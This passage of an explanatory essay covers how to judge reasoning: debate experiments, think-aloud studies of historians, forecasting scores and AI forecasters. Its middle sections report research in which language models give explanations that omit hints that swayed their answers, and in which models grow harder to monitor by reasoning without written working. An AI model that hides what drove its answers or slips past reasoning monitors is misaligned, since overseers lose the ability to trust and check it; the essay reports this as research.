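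The paper's example is testing whether a number is prime. To illustrate with a small number, suppose Alice says that 8,051 is prime. To prove it, she only has to show that no number from 2 to 89 divides it, since 90 × 90 is more than 8,051. She makes nine claims: nothing from 2 to 9 divides it, nothing from 10 to 19 does, and so on up to 89. The first eight are true, but the last is false because 8,051 is 83 × 97, which Bob can find with a calculator.

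Now suppose the number has a thousand digits and is the product of two huge primes. Bob can still show with a quick test that it is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal what divides it. If Alice splits the possible divisors into a million ranges, Bob knows that one of her claims is false but has no practical way to find it. If he has to guess which one, he will almost certainly pick a true claim and lose. Questioning Alice won't help, because she doesn't know which claim is false either.

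In this case the judge could run the quick test too. In philosophy, Bob may have no such test. Suppose Alice reaches a shocking moral conclusion by an argument with 100 independent steps, each 99 per cent likely to be true. The chance that they are all true is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so Bob is right to doubt the argument as a whole. But if he has to attack a single step, Alice can truthfully reply that it is almost certainly true.

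The paper proposes that Bob should instead estimate how likely each claim is to be true, so that he can express doubt without having to find the false one. Its proof concerns problems a computer can decide, and people rarely agree on probabilities for the steps of a moral argument. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* recommends the simpler precaution of asking judges for probabilities, so that they can report low confidence after a confusing debate instead of giving a wrong verdict. In one version of the story experiment, judges who read a finished debate were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and were right on 94 per cent of those. It is not known whether judges' confidence would be such a good guide after a debate about ethics.

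### Questions with no answer to look up

Almost all of these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers need the answers to measure judges' accuracy. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists the choice between two immigration policies as a question debaters could argue about. But in the experiments on contested subjects, judges decided what was true about masks or past policy, not which policy was better. The claim that debate would help with philosophy or policy judgment is therefore an inference.

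There are reasons to doubt the inference. Irving and colleagues point out that many judgments depend on combining several kinds of evidence, while a debate follows one line of argument. They suggest that a debater could summarise all the evidence and let the opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works if the considerations can be added up, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether it works in general. Two philosophers, for example, may agree about every consideration for and against eating meat and still disagree about how much each one matters.

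Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) are among the few who have tested debate on moral and other contentious questions, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models for their own views and kept 145 questions on which the models gave stable answers. The models then debated one another with a weaker model as judge, arguing both for and against their own views.

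The debaters won more often when defending their own views. The researchers take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But language models often have similar opinions, so the debaters may have won because the judge already agreed with them. When both sides spoke at the same time, the judge picked the same side of a question 84.5 per cent of the time on average, whichever models were debating. The judge may have been following its prior beliefs, as the researchers suspect, or it may have kept recognising the stronger case. The experiment had no answer key, so its results are consistent with both explanations.

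A second model then compared individual arguments without knowing the debaters' views. It rated the arguments debaters made against their own views as clearer and more relevant than the ones they made in favour, even though debaters won more often when defending their own views. When the debaters took turns, the judge also strongly favoured whoever spoke second, a preference unrelated to the quality of the reasoning.

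Researchers could test debate on philosophy more directly by using critiques that experts have rated. A judge would score a critique, read a debate about it and score it again, and the researchers would check whether the second score was closer to the experts'. This would measure agreement with experts rather than truth. Debate would probably help with the failed objection in the Aunt Dahlia example, because an opponent could quickly expose the mistake. It might help much less with the critique about the person born without legs, which still divided the expert raters after hours of discussion.

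## Does the reasoning on display show how the conclusion was reached?

Questioning and debate test the reasons people give for a conclusion, but not whether those reasons led them to it. Someone can decide on a hunch and then find an argument that survives every objection. Having people think aloud while they work can reveal more about the process.

### Historians thinking aloud

In *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), the educational psychologist Samuel Wineburg had eight historians and eight able high school students think aloud as they read eight documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first fighting of the American Revolutionary War. The documents contradicted one another and included eyewitness accounts, a passage from a school textbook and an extract from a novel.

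The historians had three habits that the students showed much less often:

- **Checking the source.** Historians looked at who had written a document before reading it 98 per cent of the time, and students 31 per cent of the time.
- **Corroborating.** Historians compared the accounts with one another. In a 1992 article for the American Historical Association (AHA), Wineburg describes one who remembered a detail about the colonists' battle formation and flipped back to find where it came from. It came from the novel, so he laughed and discarded it.
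- **Placing in context.** A letter to Britain complained that Massachusetts was suffering for "refusing, with her sister colonies, a submission to slavery". One historian knew that the colonies had struggled to stay united, and took the phrase as an appeal to the other colonies as well.

The historians ranked the textbook as the least trustworthy document, below even the novel. It described the colonists as standing their ground, which contradicted the witnesses on both sides. Three students ranked it at or near the top, and one called it "straight information". The average correlation between two historians' rankings was 0.65, compared with 0.14 for the students.

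The historians' greater knowledge of history did not explain the difference. Two students outscored one of the historians on a short quiz about the Revolution. A medievalist who knew only a third of the answers still noticed that the letter blamed the king's ministers while professing loyalty to the king. Darrel, the student who knew the most history in the conventional sense, thought the textbook was the most trustworthy document. Because he knew that the colonies declared independence a year later, he mistook their professed loyalty for a pretence. Wineburg concluded that most students treated the documents as containers of information, while historians treated them as things people had written for a purpose.

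This study was small and used the historians' own habits as the standard, but those habits can also lead to overconfident readings. The president of Yale called the colonists at Lexington "peasants" in his diary, and two historians took this as a sign of class snobbery. Wineburg points out that the word could simply have meant people who worked the land.

Thinking aloud revealed differences that an ordinary exam might have missed. Reisman, in *The Difficulty of Assessing Disciplinary Historical Reading*, cites a 2009 study by Reich of a New York history exam. Students who chose correct answers had often not used the kind of historical analysis that the exam was supposed to measure.

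### Signs of a good forecaster

Other researchers have looked for signs of good thinking in what people write. Forecasting suits this work because predictions can eventually be checked against events. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) compared the written justifications of the 500 most accurate and the 500 least accurate users of a forecasting website. The accurate users' justifications were almost 50 per cent longer, contained more numbers, quotations and expressions of uncertainty, and referred more to the past. A program given only the text identified a user's group correctly about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

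The program could also assess newcomers from their first justification. About two-thirds of the 100 people it ranked highest were in the more accurate half of all users. Ranking people by the accuracy of their first forecast did slightly worse and required waiting until the outcome was known.

However, good forecasters may hedge more than bad ones but be right more often when they hedge less. When Zong and colleagues compared forecasts of company earnings by the same financial analysts, the more accurate ones came with fewer expressions of uncertainty. A grader who rewarded hedging could therefore favour a good forecaster's worse forecasts.

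Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked for two habits of thought. The first, using a comparison class, means asking how often similar things have happened before. When asked whether North Korea would launch a missile that summer, one forecaster speculated about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another used a comparison class, noting that the last such launch had been in 2017. The second habit, dialectical complexity, means weighing opposing considerations instead of giving reasons for only one side.

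In tournaments held between 2010 and 2015, these two measures correlated with accuracy at 0.32 and 0.28. In a 2019 tournament the correlations were only about 0.2, but both still predicted accuracy better than text length did. Both measures were computer estimates. A program scored the use of comparison classes from words such as "average", "last" and "year", and its scores correlated with people's ratings at 0.52.

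### Copying the signs

Anyone who reads these findings can put an average and a "however" into a justification. The same tournaments give some idea of what happens when forecasters have a reason to do so. In the fourth year, the organisers judged some forecasters on how well their written reasoning followed the training guidelines, the first of which was to use comparison classes. Karvetski and colleagues estimated what this and three other conditions added, starting from untrained people who worked alone:

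| Condition | Accuracy, in standard deviations | Extra words | Comparison-class score, from 0 to 1, allowing for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | +0.09 | 16 | +0.02 |
| Working in a team | +0.18 | 9 | +0.02 |
| Being a "superforecaster" | +0.23 | 26 | +0.02 |
| Being judged on reasoning | +0.04 | 21 | +0.02 |

A grader who looked only for comparison classes would have seen the same improvement in every row, but the forecasters judged on their reasoning gained the least accuracy. They may have followed the guidelines honestly and benefited only a little, so this does not prove that they were faking. The superforecasters' figure is also partly due to selection, since the organisers had picked them for their past accuracy.

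Ten students from a school that taught historical thinking in all its history courses later did the Lexington task. They checked sources, corroborated and placed documents in context more often than the students of 1991. But they tended to sort the documents into reliable and unreliable ones, and to compare them in pairs without building an account from all eight. They seem to have learned the steps without the view of evidence that the steps are based on. A language model has been trained on far more examples of these steps than any student has read, so a remark in its output that a document's author was not an eyewitness is weak evidence that the model would treat the next document with the same care.

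### Explaining a choice afterwards

Forecasters' own accounts of their methods predicted their accuracy less well than their writing did. In the fourth year, they could tick a box to say that they had considered a comparison class. Ticking it had a correlation of 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the program's score of their writing. Some forecasters may have ticked the box carelessly, while others may have been sincere but mistaken.

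The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of such sincere mistakes in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had affected them. In another study, people who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

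Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by what they think usually causes such behaviour. Outsiders who hear only a description of the situation tend to give the same explanations. A grader who shares these ideas about causes will find a false explanation convincing, so the mistake is hard to catch.

The shoppers may have been partly right about themselves. Someone who praised the knit may have been thinking about the knit, while the position of the stockings affected how good it looked. Wineburg's method allows for this, because he asked people to report their thoughts as they had them, not to explain afterwards what had produced them. If a historian reads out the author's name and then says that the document is unreliable, we can be confident that the historian noticed the name, but less confident that the name caused the distrust. A researcher could test this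 by swapping the names on two documents and giving them to other historians.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test language models in much the same way. Many models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer. The hint test checks whether this reasoning leaves out something that affected the answer:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
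2. In a new session, ask the same question with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. If the model now chooses C, read its reasoning to see whether it mentions the remark.

Researchers also have to allow for answers that change by chance. Suppose that each question has four options, and that adding a hint moves 200 answers to C, the option it favours. Another 80 answers move between the other three options. Each of those 80 could have gone to either of two options, so chance probably sent about half as many, 40, to C. The hint explains the other 160. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 40 cases, the acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent (40 of 160), not 20 per cent (40 of 200).

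In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave hints to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0. One hint was a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. Without the hint, the model answered that it was, because Rooney is a footballer and players do shoot from outside the 18-yard box. With the hint, and with "implausible" as option A, it wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf. Hints toward wrong answers reduced accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. Only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the hint.

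In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made mentions of the hint more frequent at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

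These figures describe old models, and they don't show that the rest of the reasoning had no effect on the answer. A hint might lead a model to look at option C again and find a real argument for it. Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is faithful, either. If developers trained a model to mention every hint, it would pass the test without describing its reasoning any more accurately. Researchers could detect this by adding hints that don't affect the answer and checking whether the model cites them as reasons for its answer.

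Unlike most of the experiments on debate, the hint test does not need questions with known answers, because it only tests what makes an answer change, so it could work in philosophy. For example, a researcher could ask a model which of two essays is better, then ask again with the order reversed. If the model picks whichever essay comes first and explains each choice by the quality of the argument, its explanations leave out the effect of the order. Order is a better hint here than a famous author's name, because fame is at least weak evidence of quality and a model might reasonably consider it.

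### Less reasoning on the page

A grader can only read reasoning that a model writes down, and recent models can do harder work without writing any. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working in the institute's tests, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models had solved this way would take the student about 6 minutes.

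The trend seems to come partly from making models better in general. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models can do more without written reasoning when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's internal design have the same effect. Wang and colleagues expect written reasoning to become a less reliable way to oversee models as they grow more capable.

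A student could form an opinion of most short essays in well under 40 minutes. The institute's figures are for mathematics, so they do not show how much a model can do in philosophy without writing anything down. But a grader can no longer assume that a model needed its written reasoning to reach its verdict on an essay. The model may have reached the verdict first and written the reasons afterwards.

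The written reasoning can still be useful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that it was worth checking for signs of bad intentions, even though such checks would miss some. They also warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

Training may make written reasoning more faithful. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. The method made the reasoning more consistent with the answers and more relevant to them. But reasoning can be informative about an answer without being good. For example, "I chose A because the last five answers were A" would let a reader predict the model's answer, but it is a very bad reason to choose A.

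### Sound arguments found afterwards

An excellent argument can also be unfaithful. Mathematicians often become convinced of a theorem before they can prove it, and the proof is no worse for coming later. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished how people discover a claim from how they justify it, and a grader of arguments can do the same. If the worked examples in the Rooney case had favoured the option "plausible", the hint would have pointed to the right answer. The model could then have followed the hint and still given the correct explanation about the 18-yard box. It would deserve full marks for that explanation, which is true and supports the conclusion.

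How someone found an argument matters more when readers cannot check all of it. Suppose a committed advocate can produce a convincing argument for a position 95 per cent of the time if the position is true and 90 per cent of the time if it is false. Such an argument should raise a reader's confidence in the position from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent. Now suppose a more impartial writer would produce one 60 per cent of the time if the position were true and 20 per cent if it were false. An argument from that writer should raise the reader's confidence from 50 to 75 per cent.

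Readers who can check the whole argument don't need to rely on these odds. Checking is harder in history and ethics, because readers may not know which documents or considerations the author left out. An author who started with the conclusion is more likely to have left out those that count against it.

Faithfulness matters most to people who will rely on the same author again. Suppose a hospital administrator dislikes the idea of paying kidney donors and asks a model about it. The model advises against it, arguing that payment would put pressure on poor people. A grader can assess that argument as it stands. But the hospital also wants to know what the model will advise about other schemes, and that depends on what actually affected its answer.

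The hospital can test this by changing one thing at a time in new sessions. If concern for poor people affected the advice, the model should object less to a scheme open only to wealthy donors, though it may still object somewhat for reasons it did not mention. The hospital can also ask about the original scheme again, this time with an administrator who likes it. If the model now recommends paying donors, the administrator's opinion was affecting its advice. The argument about pressure on the poor may still be a good one, but the hospital can't rely on it to predict what the model will tell the next administrator.

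## When can forecasts stand in for an answer key?

Before a hospital relies on a model's advice about kidney donors, it could check how the model's earlier advice turned out. Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence a novice can have. Work in philosophy never yields such a record, but a grader can ask someone who argues about ethics or history to also predict elections, wars and prices, then score the predictions once the outcomes are known. If the same skill produces good forecasts and good arguments, graders could use forecast scores to decide whom to trust on questions that nobody will ever settle.

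### Scores that reward honesty

A single event cannot show that a 70 per cent forecast was wrong, because an event with a 70 per cent chance fails to happen three times in ten on average. Researchers therefore average a score over many forecasts. For the Brier score, they count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then square the difference between that number and the forecast. Lower scores are better.

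Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The reported probability p has no effect on q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting their true belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals q. Absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, seems just as fair but isn't proper. Here are the expected scores of a forecaster who believes that an event has a probability of 0.7:

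| Reported probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

Under absolute error, forecasters get the best expected score by claiming to be certain of anything they think more likely than not. The Brier and logarithmic scores, which are both proper, differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If one forecaster gave an event a 1 per cent chance, another gave it 0.1 per cent, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.980 and 0.998), while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic score is therefore better at telling forecasters apart on rare disasters, but a single forecast of 0 for something that happens makes a forecaster's average permanently infinite.

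Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasting is the best strategy only for someone who wants a good average score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that someone who wants to top a leaderboard may do better by gambling. A forecaster in 2023 who thought the next US presidential election was a toss-up could have picked a winner and based every forecast about 2025 on that guess. The result would be equally likely to be superb or terrible, and a superb score is much more likely to come first than the score from honest forecasts.

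### Calibration and resolution

Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration alone is not worth much. Suppose that 40 out of 100 events happen, and that three people made forecasts:

- Ann said 40 per cent every time.
- Ben said 70 per cent for 50 events, of which 35 happened, and 10 per cent for the other 50, of which 5 happened.
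- Cat divided the events in the same way as Ben, but said 90 per cent where he said 70.

Ann and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben gave any indication of which events would happen. His forecasts have resolution, which means that the events he called likely happened more often than those he called unlikely. The Brier score takes account of both properties:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

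Uncertainty depends only on the share of events that happened, and here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. To find Ben's resolution, we compare how often events happened in each of his groups with the overall rate of 0.4. Both groups differ from it by 0.3, so his resolution is 0.3², or 0.09. Cat's calibration error is 0.2² for half her forecasts and zero for the rest, an average of 0.02.

| | Uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
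|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Ben | 0.24 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Cat | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Cat has the worst calibration of the three, but her forecasts are much more useful than Ann's. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. This is evidence that the platforms are generally well calibrated, but Ann's forecasts would pass the same test.

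### How many forecasts are enough?

Luck can easily hide a difference in skill. Suppose one forecaster's Brier score is better than another's by 0.02 in the long run, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. After n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.15 ÷ √n. By the usual convention, researchers want the gap to be about two standard errors:

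0.02 = 2 × 0.15 ÷ √n, so n = (0.30 ÷ 0.02)² = 225

Even with 225 questions, researchers would have only about a 50 per cent chance of a significant result, because luck is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. They would need about 440 questions for an 80 per cent chance.

A gap of 0.02 is realistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in its sample.

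The questions also have to be independent, and questions about the same subject often aren't. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, with prices on Polymarket, a betting market. On 16 US Senate races, the superforecasters scored 0.086 and the market 0.101 (lower is better), assuming the Democrat won a close race in Alaska. But about three-quarters of that gap comes from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters gave the Democrats better chances than the market did and all three Democrats won. If a national swing toward the Democrats decided those races, the superforecasters got credit three times for one correct judgment.

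### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck by how much respected geopolitical analysts disagreed about the cold war and what would happen next, according to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026). If experts could differ that much, it was unclear what made them experts. Tetlock began to collect their forecasts and wait for the outcomes.

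In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported on 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living. They made tens of thousands of forecasts over nearly two decades. Many questions had three options, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave each option the same probability, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends. Specialists had hardly any advantage on their own subjects.

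Experts who explained most things with one big idea forecast worse than those who combined many smaller ones. Experts whom journalists sought out were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. A bold story with a single cause is easy to follow and broadcast, so some of the features that make an expert convincing may be signs of a poor forecaster.

From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament between university teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned people to work alone or in groups, with or without training in probability. After two years the project was so far ahead that the agency dropped the other teams. Each year the project grouped its most accurate 2 per cent of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into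 teams together. Karvetski and colleagues later studied the forecasters' written justifications.

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2 per cent would have done so. They put the correlation between people's scores in successive years at about 0.65, so a forecaster who was two standard deviations better than average one year could expect to be about 1.3 standard deviations better the next. The rest of the first year's lead was probably luck.

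This is strong evidence that some people are persistently better at forecasting, but it doesn't settle why. Superforecasters gained able teammates and a title to live up to, so some of their continued success may come from how the project treated them. The participants were also volunteers who liked forecasting enough to do it for years, and they could choose which questions to answer.

The choice of questions matters more for judging reasoning. The organisers needed questions whose answers would be beyond dispute, usually within a year. They could ask whether a government would fall by December, but not whether it deserved to, or whether an earlier government would have survived with a different finance minister.

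### Models against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests AI systems on events that have not happened yet. Half the questions concern data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models.

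In May, AI systems matched superforecasters on data series. In July, the institute reported that Cassi's system had become the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions, which more often concern one-off events. The institute cautioned that the margins of error overlap a great deal, so the results suggest parity more than an AI lead.

Good Judgment disputed such comparisons twice. In April, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objected that people were citing a leaderboard that covered only data series, while superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. Cassi's system has since closed that lead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* made a more lasting objection, that the institute compares improving models with forecasts superforecasters made in 2024. Because the models and superforecasters answered different questions, the institute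 has to adjust for difficulty, and it accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids this problem by giving the same new questions to AI bots and to a team of ten professional forecasters, whose answers it hides from the bots. For each yes-or-no question, it compares the two teams with a version of the logarithmic score:

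100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of 0 means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages for the ten best bots, combined into a team:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
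| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically assigned about 18 per cent less probability to the actual outcome than the professionals did. By the summer of 2026 the difference was about a quarter of one per cent, far too small to distinguish from luck. In spring the scores varied so much between questions that a gap of 1.25 points would have needed about 850 questions to reach two standard errors, and Metaculus used 99. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer.

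Adding more bots made the team worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The weaker bots must have shared enough errors to pull the average away from the best bots' forecasts.

People and bots also compete in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, found that AI agents held five of the top ten places that August. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won the Cup for the first time. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that in July a few top superforecasters had said they were no longer confident of beating the bots. Luck can affect who wins a single Cup, but the win and the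 other results together leave little doubt that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people.

### Answers that leak from the future

Live tournaments take months, so researchers often test models on past events and tell them to forecast as if it were an earlier date. If any news of the outcome reaches the model, the results overstate how well it forecasts.

Some of a model's apparent forecasting skill may come from outcomes in its training data. Paleka and colleagues show that the knowledge cutoff dates developers publish are only rough guides. A version of GPT-4o normally answered that it had no knowledge of events after October 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on November 15, though earlier reports could have been enough to predict the date.

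A search engine can leak later information too, even if it returns only old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about American politics. The date had no special political meaning until rioters attacked the US Capitol in 2021, but the engine was using later information to rank the old pages.

Even the choice of question can reveal the answer. In 2021 a forecaster could reasonably have wondered whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If researchers include this question in a test in 2025, the answer must be no, because a yes could not be confirmed before 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one dataset, and 10 per cent in another, could be deduced in this way. Questions written from old news reports have a related fault. One such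 question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked unless it had happened.

A small leak is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, suppose that leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the outcome. The remaining distance is 1 − w times as large, so its square is (1 − w)² times as large, and the model's Brier score falls by a share of

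1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

If the honest forecast was 40 per cent and the event happened, the Brier score should be 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70 per cent, reduces the score to 0.09. That is three-quarters of the improvement the forecaster would get from knowing the answer. The improvement is largest for outcomes that surprised people, which are the questions on which a skilled forecaster would most want to stand out.

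Researchers often look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than on events after it. Zhang and Stadie ran this kind of check on five leading models, using only events after their cutoffs, which the models could not have memorised. Four still seemed to show leakage because they did better on the earlier events. The actual reason was that they legitimately had more information about the world just after their training ended than about the world months later. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot separate this advantage from leakage, however many questions there are. They propose looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events.

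Live questions make all this unnecessary, because nobody has written about the outcome when the model makes its forecast. However, the model can still find and copy other people's forecasts.

### Base rates and borrowed prices

Forecasters can do fairly well without knowing much about the events in question. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring bot tournament resolved to no. A forecaster who gave every question a 33 per cent chance of yes would have scored about 0.22, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent. More detailed base rates help more, and the Forecasting Research Institute suspects that AI systems have an advantage on data series because they can look up a lot of data and calculate how often similar changes have happened.

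On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price from about ten days before their answers are due. That price already reflects other people's judgment, so forecasters can simply copy it, even though these questions were supposed to require more judgment. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) calculates that copying the price scores about 70.9 on the benchmark's scale, where always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100.

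Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, came closest to significantly beating it. The institute's baseline models, which have no tools such as web search, scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by repeating the price unchanged.

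This makes the raw scores poor evidence of reasoning, though it doesn't prove that the best systems were copying. Half the market questions had prices within 5 points of 0 or 100 per cent, and any competent forecaster would give a forecast near the price on those. Superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." On the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. The difference is what they added to the market's judgment, but 57 questions is a small sample for measuring a gap of this size.

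Using base rates takes reasoning, because someone has to decide which past events are similar. For a ceasefire, a forecaster could use all ceasefires, those in the same region, or those signed by the same two governments, and these may give very different answers. The choice takes knowledge and can be defended or attacked with arguments. But a forecaster can be excellent at making it and still have little practice in finding a hidden premise or noticing that an objection doesn't address the claim it is meant to refute.

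The score also applies only to the final number, not the accompanying text. Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models, so a success may not show that any one model's argument was sound. Even a single forecaster may write a poor justification for a good number. The hospital's test would help here too. If a model predicts that a ceasefire will hold because both armies are short of ammunition, its forecast should change in a new session where it is told that one army has been resupplied.

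### From one subject to another

Forecasting skill may not carry over to forecasts about a new subject, let alone to every kind of judgment. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts about AI progress with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

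For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that forecasters also gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem during 2026. The Millennium Problems are a set of prize problems in mathematics that includes the Riemann hypothesis.

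One likely cause is that forecasters give extra weight to things staying as they are, which usually works because most things change slowly. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd admits that he made forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. A habit that works for elections and wars can fail in a field that is changing unusually quickly, and a good record on those subjects doesn't show whether it will.

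The evidence is limited, partly because the errors, like those in the Senate races, are not independent. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would be too low on revenue, mathematics and programming. Superforecasters were also right about some things. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees there have been none. Epoch AI found that forecasters in another survey had mostly done well on benchmark scores for 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7, though they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

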